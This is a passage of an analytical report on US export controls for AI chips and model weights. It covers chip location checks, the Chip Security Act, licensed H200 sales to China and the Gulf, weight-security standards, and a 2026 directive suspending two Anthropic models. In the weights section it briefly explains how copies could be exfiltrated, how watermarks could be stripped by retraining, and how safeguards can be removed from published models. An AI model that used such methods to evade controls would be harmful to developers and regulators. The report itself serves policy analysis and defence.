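### Inspections, return requests and tamper-evident hardware

Avellar and Grunewald compare timing with several other ways to check a chip's location and recommend combining them. The table also includes a secure processor, a method from the literature on international agreements.

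| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Timed reply | A working chip is within a certain distance | Needs power and a connection |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in the building, and whether they work | Expensive, so visits are rare |
| Video inspection | Much the same, at lower cost | Staged or AI-generated video |
| Return request | A selected chip can reach a nearby US office within a day or two | Substitute chips; trained staff needed |
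| Tamper-resistant secure processor | The chip is following set rules, possibly including rules on location | May require new chips |

An inspector can see things that a timed reply can't reveal, such as whether a building has room for the servers its owner claims to have bought. But people can deceive inspectors. In the Super Micro case, the accused allegedly moved labels from real servers to dummy ones, and one of the accused allegedly posed as a law-firm assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend confirming a serial number by having the powered-on chip prove its identity cryptographically, a test that a dummy server with a genuine label would fail.

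Under a return request, BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a US embassy or similar office. The deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from China in time. Data centres already swap faulty chips, and BIS could lend replacements to reduce the disruption. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

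All these checks depend on knowing which chips or sites to examine. International nuclear inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s partly because they relied heavily on routine visits to particular facilities. Checks on registered chips would likewise miss unregistered ones, even if every registered chip passed.

Other proposals would change the hardware itself. One, FlexHEG, would add a secure processor that outsiders could trust to apply agreed rules to the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that designers could then add location checks in less than a year. A strong enough version might make those checks unnecessary, because governments could remotely enforce limits on the chip wherever it was.

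The research organisation RAND proposed a licensing system in 2024 under which a chip could do only a limited amount of processing before its user had to renew a licence. This would let a government stop someone from using a diverted chip after it has left the country, which BIS cannot do today. It would also leave honest buyers dependent on a foreign company or government for permission to keep using equipment they own. Location checks are much easier to accept because they avoid this dependence, but they can only detect a diversion.

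### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. It also required exporters to notify BIS if they obtained credible information that someone had moved a chip to an unauthorised place or tampered with its location verification mechanism.

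The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that this version would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a further revised text to the annual defence bill.

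**What companies must verify.** Commerce would have a year to require a mechanism showing whether a chip has been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern". These are countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others that Commerce adds. Showing that a chip is outside these destinations would be enough for this part of the Act, so the mechanism wouldn't have to detect other illegal transfers, such as a company moving chips from Malaysia to Thailand without a required licence.

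Commerce could accept timed replies, periodic on-site audits, or statements from a US-headquartered company that it still controls its chips and can account for them. It could also approve other methods and vary the requirements by region and company. This flexibility helps data centres that keep their systems off the internet for security. But *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. An operator with weeks of warning could hide the fact that chips were missing. Commerce could fix this by requiring surprise visits in its regulations.

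Under the June text, Commerce "may" require reports but doesn't have to, which makes it weaker than the original bill, though the reporting duty it allows is broader. A company could have to report whenever a mechanism "fails to confirm" that a chip has not gone illegally to a destination of concern, once the company has had reasonable time to investigate or make repairs. This suits timed replies, because a chip in China may stop responding and leave its exporter with no credible information about its location.

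The Act expressly does not direct Commerce to require kill switches (which disable a chip remotely), geofences (which restrict a chip to certain places), location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or anything that meaningfully weakens a chip's cybersecurity. The CAIS Action Fund describes the Act as explicitly forbidding kill switches, but that seems too strong, because these clauses limit what the Act tells Commerce to do, and another clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers.

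Commerce could also waive the requirements if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage and were inconsistent with national security. It would first have to conclude that its other export-control powers had not solved the problem of competing foreign chips that lack such mechanisms, and give Congress 30 days' notice with a quantitative analysis.

The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, while the Senate's version was stalled, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In early December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include the Chip Security Act in the final package. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that the Act had changed little in these negotiations. Both chambers still had to pass the package, but the Act was likely to become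 law.

### The case for the Act

Supporters argue that smugglers have repeatedly defeated checks based on paperwork and visits. In March 2026, after the Super Micro indictment, Cotton and Huizenga asked Commerce to start requiring technical measures without waiting for the law. According to Senator Cotton's office, they acknowledged that "no tool is foolproof" but argued that better checks would let American companies sell abroad with more confidence.

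Their case doesn't require perfect detection. BIS has few inspectors, and even a crude signal could help it decide where to send them. A smuggler trying to defeat the check would have to spend money, acquire technical skills and risk leaving evidence of tampering.

Supporters also expect honest buyers to benefit. The original *Chip Security Act* (2025), published by Rep. Huizenga's office, envisaged larger and faster shipments to partner countries once officials could check where chips were. That would help a Malaysian data centre that now needs a licence. But the June text requires Commerce only to report any recommendations for looser controls, so buyers might have to accept the checks without getting easier access.

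### Security weaknesses

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law objected that location checks could give attackers a new way into chips. The same chip models run in American government agencies, hospitals and infrastructure, so a single flaw could be widespread. The group compared the proposal to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. A researcher found a major flaw in the Clipper chip the following year.

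The CAIS Action Fund replies that the Clipper chip let officials read private messages, while a timed reply reveals nothing about what a chip is computing. It adds that recent chips can already prove their identity and send operating data over a network. This answers the comparison well but does not fully answer the worry about new flaws, since any added software can contain mistakes. Operators can reduce that risk if outsiders can inspect the code, and the monitoring program that Nvidia's customers install is open source.

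Part of the security objection was to a provision in the original Senate bill that would have had officials study ways to modify the functionality of illegally acquired chips. Under the June text, officials must instead study how to prevent tampering and unauthorised use, and must prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when they develop later requirements.

### Feasibility and privacy

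In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account. Nvidia's new requirement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible in general, but it doesn't show how well the system would work against a capable smuggler.

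Some operators object to sharing the location of their equipment. The CAIS Action Fund answers that companies would keep the location data and contact the government only about credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That describes when exporters would have had to notify BIS under the original bill, but both that bill and the June text would also let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user, and require companies to supply the information. The data would therefore not necessarily stay with companies, though supporters can argue that the record justifies the loss of privacy.

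### Buyers' trust and China's complaints

Foreign customers may not want chips that let an American company or agency check on them, and industry groups warn that they could turn to Huawei or another supplier. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the alternative is to restrict sales to any country with a smuggling risk, which would also drive buyers away. Which effect is larger depends partly on how good the competing chips are. Transformer reported in 2025 that Huawei remained far behind in both quality and scale, which limited buyers' alternatives at the time.

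Chinese authorities raised concerns about the security of Nvidia's chips in the summer of 2025, while Congress was considering the bill. Nvidia responded that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. A location check based on timing requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. It confirms roughly where a chip is and can't turn it off.

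That reply may not satisfy a Chinese buyer, who has to trust both the software and later updates to it. The United States can reasonably give little weight to complaints about chips smuggled into China, but the complaint matters more commercially for chips sold there with a licence. Timing would also be of limited use for licensed chips, because a response from near Beijing could come from the approved buyer or from a military laboratory in the same city.

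### Who is using the chip

Every chip in the invented Malaysian data centre could reply to the Singapore server in 6 milliseconds while the data centre rented all of them to the company in China. The replies would be genuine and the chips would be in the right place. If the data centre sold 500 of them to a firm across the road, reply times would barely change.

Nvidia has said it will apply the November 2026 remote-access rule worldwide. The Chip Security Act would let Commerce record each chip's current end user, but someone who knows the customer would have to supply the name.

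Fleet Intelligence collects some information about use, including power consumption and how busy each chip is. Heavy, steady use of thousands of chips for several weeks might suggest that somebody was training a large model, but it would not show who.

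## Chip sales to China and the Gulf on conditions, 2025 to 2026

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China in exchange for a 25% surcharge, as Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported. BIS implemented the decision in its rule of 15 January 2026. Because the licence sends the chips to China, showing that a chip is outside China doesn't help, so the rule relies on other conditions.

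The conditions that apply inside China have hardly been tested, because Beijing restricted imports and few licensed chips appear to have reached the mainland by November 2026.

### Which chips qualify

The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Bandwidth is the rate at which a processor exchanges data with its memory, and a low rate can leave a fast processor idle. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are under both limits. A chip that exceeds either limit still faces a presumption of denial.

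The January rule discourages companies from designing new chips to fall just below the limits, because it covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. The 50% volume cap would have much the same effect, since a chip designed only for China has no American sales.

Applicants have to certify nine sets of facts and commitments. They can apply before the certificate is ready if they commit to submitting it before export. BIS promises to "routinely confirm" the relevant parts. It expected the change to add about 100 applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or 17 minutes per application. That seems very little time to document a supply forecast, a buyer's screening procedures and a list of remote users.

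### Testing, supply and foundry capacity

The laboratory that tests the chips must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It chooses the sample and confirms that the chips' computing power, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed are no higher than the application states. The exporter picks the laboratory, so the laboratory has some reason to please the exporter. But BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another.

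The exporter must also show that sales to China won't delay any American order for its advanced chips, including chips other than the H200. American customers whose orders are delayed have a reason to complain to BIS, so officials needn't rely entirely on the exporter. Congress had considered requiring chip companies to serve American buyers first, but removed the provision from the 2026 defence law, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Nvidia had opposed the provision.

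In a related certificate, the exporter must show that making chips for China won't use foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users. This depends on what the foundry would have made without the Chinese order. Nvidia and TSMC, which makes the H200, are best placed to know that, but both profit from the sale.

### The 25% tariff and why chips must pass through the United States

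On 14 January Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips. The White House proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses. Nvidia has to import the H200 from Taiwan, where TSMC makes it, for testing before sending it to China. The law firm Covington (2026) concludes that the tariff would presumably apply to those imports.

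Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they later export, but the proclamation rules this out. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects its share as an import duty.

The tariff, along with the laboratory test, helps explain why BIS kept the presumption of denial for re-exports. If Nvidia could ship H200s directly from Taiwan to Shanghai, American customs wouldn't collect the tariff.

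The exemptions give importers another reason to lie about where their chips will be used. An importer could avoid the duty by claiming that chips were for an American data centre, then send them abroad, although it would still need an export licence. The proclamation lets the Commerce Secretary introduce end-use certifications to administer the tariff.

The tariff doesn't discourage a buyer in China from diverting chips, because the duty is the same whether the buyer keeps them or passes them on, and none of it is refunded for compliance. It may even make smuggled chips slightly more attractive by raising the cost of licensed ones.

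### Promises about users and model weights

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical-weapon or biological-weapon use. Before shipment, BIS can check the named parties against its lists, but it cannot check later customers.

BIS's introduction to the rule refers to "rigorous" customer screening by the buyer. The binding text requires only that the exporter obtain and submit a description of the buyer's procedures. The exporter must also describe the buyer's physical security, but the rule sets no minimum standard. BIS can refuse an application if it finds either description inadequate.

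The list of remote users covers only those the buyer intends to serve, and the rule doesn't require the exporter to update it as customers change. The list is also limited to users from eight specified places, so a Malaysian front company with a Malaysian parent would not have to appear on it.

Read literally, the ban on passing trained weights to undisclosed end users would stop a cloud company from publishing them, because it can't name everyone who might download them. Another clause forbids the company from giving barred parties remote access, direct or indirect, to an algorithm trained on the chips. Neither limit would restrict a company that used the chips only for itself, although its weights could be just as useful to a military laboratory.

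The exporter may verify compliance through the buyer, so the buyer can in effect vouch for itself. Nvidia still resisted the customer-screening terms, according to a Reuters report relayed by Tahir (2026) in *NVIDIA (NVDA) Must Comply with Strict U.S. Licensing Terms*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had to accept its licence terms.

### Checks before shipment and after delivery

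| Condition | Checked before shipment | Promised for afterwards | Who could verify it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance limits | Laboratory tests a sample | None | Anyone with access to a chip |
| 50% volume cap | BIS reviews the seller's figures | None | BIS, from sales and export records |
| American supply | BIS reviews the seller's data | No delay to American orders | American customers |
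| Foundry capacity | BIS reviews the seller's data | No diversion of capacity | The foundry and the seller |
| 25% tariff | Customs collects it on import | None | Customs, from its records |
| Physical security | BIS reads a description | Buyer keeps the chips secure | An inspector on site |
| No military or barred users | BIS checks named parties | No remote access for them | The buyer, or an auditor with its records |
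| Customer screening and remote users | BIS reads the procedures and list | Buyer screens its customers | The buyer, or an auditor with its records |
| Model weights | None | No unauthorised transfer | The buyer; outsiders only if a copy surfaces |

The rule's text supports the view that officials get most of their certainty before shipment, but only for some conditions. By then, they can be fairly sure that the chips meet the performance limits and that the seller is within the cap and has paid the duty. BIS also receives the security description, screening procedures and user list before shipment, but these are mostly statements about how the buyer will behave.

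The rule requires no report, audit or inspection after delivery. BIS can add such terms to an individual licence, and Nvidia says its approvals carried "strict conditions", but BIS probably could not enforce many of them. Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall* reports that the bureau had lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff and that approvals were taking months. Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler insisted on examining nearly every application himself.

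### Nearly 900,000 chips approved

Nvidia received its first H200 licence, for a small number of chips, in early 2026. Licensing information is normally confidential, but on 19 November the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to release it. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter.

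The approvals dated from December 2025 to May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists some of the largest. Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to BYD. AMD could sell 75,000 each to DiDi, Kuaishou, a ByteDance subsidiary and a Tencent subsidiary. The repeated 75,000 looks like a limit for each buyer, but ByteDance and Tencent, counting their subsidiaries, could each buy that many from both Nvidia and AMD.

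It is also unclear how the volume cap applies to AMD's four approvals. BIS's introduction applies the cap to total shipments of a product to China and Macau. Covington describes it as a limit on what the seller exports under "the license", which could mean that each licence is counted separately. If the cap covers total shipments, AMD would need to sell 600,000 MI325Xs in the US to ship all 300,000 approved chips. If each licence is counted separately, selling 150,000 could be enough.

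Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which are all on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, received approvals for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the 879,000 approved. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the Megaspeed listing, called this "astonishing" and doubted there had been a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

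The approvals may be consistent with the January rule, which excludes "military end users" as the EAR defines them. BIS evidently did not think being on the Pentagon's list was enough to meet that definition. A condition against military use may therefore be much narrower than it sounds.

The committee also says that Nvidia asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help it sell chips to Chinese companies. The committee does not say in its statement whether BIS approved those requests.

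### Few deliveries and a stockpile in Hong Kong

The committee's records, dated 11 May, list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped". In July Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Shipments then increased, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. The Hopper family includes the H200, but Nvidia has not disclosed the H200's share of those sales.

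On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

By then the Chinese government had become a major obstacle. In January, according to Covington, it reportedly told companies that it would allow H200 imports only in special cases, such as for research institutions. By July officials were reportedly willing to allow limited purchases for training AI models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total. They wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for running trained models.

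About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

The estimate of 600,000 stockpiled chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue of $2.4 billion, which works out to only $4,000 per chip. Sellers in mainland China were asking about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, or more than $110,000 per chip. Even allowing for the rest of the server and a large mark-up for scarcity, $4,000 is implausibly low. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sales, or the estimate of the stockpile is too high.

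China's import rules may have helped create the stockpile. Chinese companies must keep most of their US-licensed chips outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). But the January rule favours only sales to users in China and Macau. If Alibaba wanted the chips for a data centre in Malaysia, its supplier's application would face a presumption of denial. Hong Kong is outside the mainland, but US export law treats it as part of China, so it is one of the few places where a company could satisfy both governments.

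A large store of valuable chips in Hong Kong would be an obvious diversion risk. The price of an H200 server on the mainland had roughly tripled in a year, and CNA's sources say small quantities of chips were already arriving through intermediaries and indirect routes. The January rule covers security at the buyer's site but does not address chips that spend months in storage on the way. If the authorities let them in, inspectors could count boxed chips in a warehouse much more easily than trace who uses them in a data centre.

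### Security duties and investment in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have needed licences since BIS extended its chip controls to much of the Middle East in 2023. In November 2025 the administration approved tens of thousands of advanced chips for the two countries, worth an estimated $1 billion, according to a letter by Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, both Democrats. Fox News quoted the letter in *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*.

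The Commerce Department named the buyers as G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s if it met security and reporting requirements. The GB300 is newer and considerably more powerful than the H200. The department did not publish the detailed requirements with its announcement, so outsiders could not judge how strict they were.

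The Emirates had also agreed in May 2025 to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as the ones it was building at home. It promised to align its security rules more closely with American ones and to protect American technology from diversion.

This arrangement depends less than the China rule on testing the product and more on a continuing relationship with the buyer. The Gulf buyers have to report to American officials, which the January rule doesn't require after delivery. They also have more to lose if they expect to need many more American chips, whereas Beijing is encouraging Chinese companies to use domestic ones.

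The promised investment would discourage diversion only if the investor could lose something because of a breach, such as the right to expand or the next delivery of chips. Otherwise the investment is part of the price, like the tariff. A government that has won a large investment may also be reluctant to punish the investor.

Meeks objected to the Gulf approvals because of the two countries' human rights records and their close relations with China. Security requirements could reduce the risk that the chips or their computing power reach China, but they wouldn't address his concern about how the two governments might use the chips.

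### The administration's case and its critics

Kessler argued that controls should change with technology. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), he said that H200 sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long argued that keeping American companies out of China could help their Chinese competitors. If Huawei will soon offer a chip nearly as good as the H200, the United States loses revenue and gains little by refusing to sell it.

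John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, disputed the claim about Huawei. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reports his view that Huawei's apparent progress came from a chip it had obtained illegally through shell companies. He expected its next product to be worse because it would depend on Chinese factories. He also argued that total computing power matters more than the performance of each chip.

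His second argument exposes a gap in the rule. The only limit on total computing power is the 50% cap, which applies to each product separately. Chinese companies can also buy weaker chips outside the rule. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful chip that complies with the controls.

Other critics thought the whole approach was wrong. Meeks and Warren pointed out that the Export Control Reform Act makes it US policy to restrict exports that would significantly strengthen another country's military, and that the Justice Department had itself called chips such as the H200 "integral to modern military applications". Senator Mark Warner complained of a "haphazard and transactional approach to export policy", according to Lokmat Times' *Trump's chip export move to China sparks bipartisan outcry*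 (2025).

A defender of the rule replied at a House hearing in January that it excluded military end users and included specific controls on remote access. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that Meeks answered that the Justice Department had just broken up a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s to China. Although the smuggling case shows that some companies will evade a ban, it doesn't show that a licensed buyer would break its promises.

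Events in 2026 gave neither side much support. Beijing's restrictions undermined the hope that Chinese companies would stay dependent on Nvidia's better chips, but they also prevented the rapid build-up that critics feared. So few chips were delivered that the absence of a known breach is almost no evidence of whether the conditions on remote users and weights would work.

Mast proposed giving Congress a say before shipment, as it has for foreign sales of military equipment. In January his committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would ban exports of the most powerful chips to countries of concern and require licences for others. Congress would have 30 days to block a licence by joint resolution, according to Forkast. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a post saying it would restrict the President's freedom to manage chip exports. By July the Senate Armed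 Services Committee had included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill.

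## Licences for model weights and for access to a released model, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025 the United States introduced the first export controls on AI model weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. They were part of the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS never enforced them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted who could use two models already in service, although their developer, Anthropic, wasn't giving customers the weights. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer the same day.

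### The control on closed weights

The Diffusion Rule added model weights to BIS's control list as ECCN 4E091. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains that the entry covered the parameters of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Parameters meant any values that a model learns in training. The operation count included later training, such as fine-tuning (training a finished model further for a particular purpose), but not collecting and preparing data.

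A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the peak speed of an H100, would need more than 3,000 years to reach that threshold. Ten thousand of them would need about four months. BIS considered the number of training operations a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). This number is convenient for licensing because a developer knows roughly what it will be before training begins. But it is a poor guide to the performance of a model trained more efficiently.

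The entry didn't cover published weights, or closed models weaker than the best published one. In the text reproduced by AGORA, BIS compared models by training operations. A closed model was exempt if its training had taken fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model on widely used benchmarks. Restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. However, a Chinese company could have raised the American threshold by publishing a strong model.

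Exports of controlled weights needed a licence for every destination. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to any recipient headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, outside the United States and 18 close allies.

Under a licence exception, companies from those 19 countries could often receive weights without applying to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), even at a site in Malaysia, if they kept the weights in a facility that met detailed security standards. The exception did not cover sites in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo. BIS said in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that American developers might need to store models abroad to give foreign customers good service. A developer that wanted to give the same weights to a Malaysian company would have needed a licence, which BIS expected to refuse.

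The control also covered weights that had never been in the United States. If a developer in Brazil trained a large closed model on chips subject to US controls, the weights became subject to them too, as did fine-tuned versions and versions compressed by storing each number less precisely. Gibson Dunn concluded that few closed models above the threshold would have fallen outside the rule, because nearly all advanced chips depend on American technology. The firm also doubted that foreign developers would all learn of this US claim over their weights or submit to it. The Brazilian developer's weights would never pass through American customs, so BIS would have depended on the developer, its cloud company or an informant to report them.

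### Training for foreign companies

In red flag 28, BIS treated training large models for certain foreign customers as a substantial risk of a later export. According to Faegre Drinker, the red flag applied even when the customer was the American subsidiary of a foreign group. In that case, the cloud company hands over the finished weights within the United States, and the export happens if the subsidiary sends them to its foreign parent.

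BIS warned that the cloud company might have aided and abetted a violation if the customer exported the model without a licence. A warning that applies even when nothing about the customer is suspicious is easier to defend for weights than for chips, because the hand-over may be the last time anyone outside the customer's business can ask a question.

Data-centre companies that wanted BIS's "validated end user" status faced a stricter rule. They could not train a controlled model for a customer from outside the 19 countries without BIS's permission, but they could fine-tune one if this took no more than a quarter of the operations used in the original training. They could also sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. BIS expressly allowed API access unless it introduced equivalent restrictions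 for computing inside the United States.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule before companies had to comply with any of these conditions, so nobody knows how well the conditions on weights would have worked. Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 rule then removed ECCN 4E091, along with the claim over weights made abroad and the licence exception.

### Copying a terabyte in 13 minutes

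Suppose BIS had licensed the export of a model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte. The file would be one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. An employee with a 10-gigabit connection could copy it in about 13 minutes:

8 × 10^12 bits / 10^10 bits per second = 800 seconds

The original would still be in place afterwards, so an inspector would find nothing missing. An employee who wanted to avoid attention could send the copy at one megabyte a second, which would take less than 12 days and be harder to pick out from a data centre's normal traffic.

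A single leak is also more serious than a small theft of chips, because one file contains the whole model. If 20 sites each hold a copy, and each independently has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Halving either the number of sites or the risk at each site would reduce this to about 18%, but a limit on the number of sites is much easier to write into a licence.

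Anyone who obtains the file needs chips to run it, so chip controls offer some protection. But a server with eight H200s has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold this model. Chip controls could limit how many people use a stolen model at once but do little to stop a small group from using it.

A clean record is very weak evidence that nothing has leaked. If officials put the chance of a leak at 20% and would detect only one leak in 20, a year without signs of a leak lowers their estimate to about 19%.

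### Secure storage and usage logs

Since officials can't count unknown copies, they have to check the precautions that make copying difficult. The Diffusion Rule's security standards, which AGORA reproduces in full, are a useful guide to what a licence could require. Weights had to be stored on devices that no other organisation used. The core server area could not have windows, and the site needed either constant guard patrols or an alarm system with a response time of 15 minutes. The operator had to vet anyone who could enter without an escort. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance with the main standards every year.

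An inspector can check most of these things on a visit. They are evidence of how likely a leak is, but can't establish whether one has already happened.

The standards also required operators to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, decide what output rate its legitimate purpose required, and prevent it from exceeding that rate. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the operator could offer only a narrow, well-defined API and had to secure it against attempts to reconstruct the model.

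For the one-terabyte model, the six-month test sets a limit of about 63 kilobytes a second. A user who receives 50 words or word fragments a second gets roughly 200 bytes, so about 320 simultaneous users would reach the limit. Any popular service would exceed it and have to use a narrow API. The slower rates are more practical for connections that should carry little data, such as a maintenance link, where a sudden rise in traffic would be suspicious.

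The operator also had to keep logs of how people used the system. A log might show that one account had read the entire weights file. But the operator owns the log, and an administrator who copies the weights may be able to delete the entry. Sending each entry to an outside auditor as soon as the system creates it would make deletion much harder. This wouldn't help if the operator itself wanted to pass on the weights and kept the copying out of the log.

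### Decryption keys and marked copies

Hardware can take some of this control away from the operator. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key until a machine proves that it is on an approved list:

1. The data centre loads the encrypted weights onto a server.
2. Security hardware in the server signs a report that identifies the chips and the software running on them.
3. The developer's key service checks the signature and compares the report with its list of approved machines and software.
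4. If everything matches, the service sends the key to a protected area of memory that the data centre's staff can't read. The server decrypts the weights there and runs the model.

Someone who copies the encrypted file can't use it without the key. The developer can also refuse to release the key the next time the server restarts, which gives it a limited way to recall exported weights. A licence could require both encryption and the ability to withhold the key, and an official could test the key service by requesting a key for an unapproved machine.

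The method depends on security hardware that the data centre's operator physically controls and may have months to attack. A flaw in the approved software could also expose the weights. Anyone who stole an unencrypted copy from the developer's network would bypass the system. Even if everything worked, a barred customer could still query the model on an approved machine.

A developer can also mark each recipient's copy, for example by making tiny changes to the weights that hardly affect performance, or by training the copy to give a distinctive answer to a secret question. If a copy turned up on the internet, the developer could tell which recipient's it was.

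A mark can identify whose copy leaked but not who is to blame, because the recipient may have sold the weights or been hacked. A licence could hold the recipient responsible in either case, which would give the recipient a reason to spend money on security. But a thief may be able to remove the mark by training the model further, and two dishonest recipients could compare their copies to find where the marks differ. A mark also doesn't help if the thief runs the model privately and no outsider sees it.

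### Publishing the weights

Once a developer publishes weights for anyone to download, there is no specific recipient on whom a government can impose conditions. People can copy the weights without telling the developer, and they can often remove the model's safeguards by training it further. The developer can take the file off its own website but can't recall the copies. A government that wants to set conditions on later transfers has to do so before publication.

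US law gives little opportunity to make the export of published model weights conditional on later transfers. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) generally do not apply to published software or technology, meaning software or technology made available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution. There are exceptions, including one for some encryption software. It is less clear whether a model counts as published if anyone can download it but its terms limit redistribution.

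The Diffusion Rule stated that its security standards for data centres should not prevent the intentional publication of weights. A developer would have needed a licence to send a controlled model's weights to one company in Singapore, and BIS would probably have refused it. But if the developer posted the same weights online for anyone to download, including people in China, the control would no longer have applied.

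BIS may have expected the exemption for openly published weights to matter little. It pointed out that weights are valuable intellectual property, because the designs and code behind a model are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. Few companies would give away their most expensive product to avoid an export licence. Still, the exemption leaves the decision about open release to the developer, and a foreign developer outside American jurisdiction could publish in any case.

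A developer that keeps a model's weights private and sells access to it has much more control than one that hands over the weights, because it can still refuse a customer, change the safeguards or switch the model off. In June 2026, the United States directed a developer to use that control.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of its new model on 9 June 2026. DW reported that Claude Fable 5 was widely available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 was mostly restricted to vetted organisations. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacked some of Fable 5's safeguards, according to National Law Review.

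According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive on 12 June to suspend access to the model for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's other models were not affected.

Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers. It couldn't reliably tell the two groups apart, because an AI company usually knows who holds and pays for an account but not the nationality of each person who uses it. A business customer might have built the model into software for hundreds of employees. Automated systems can also send requests without anyone logging in to the AI service directly, as the National Law Review notes.

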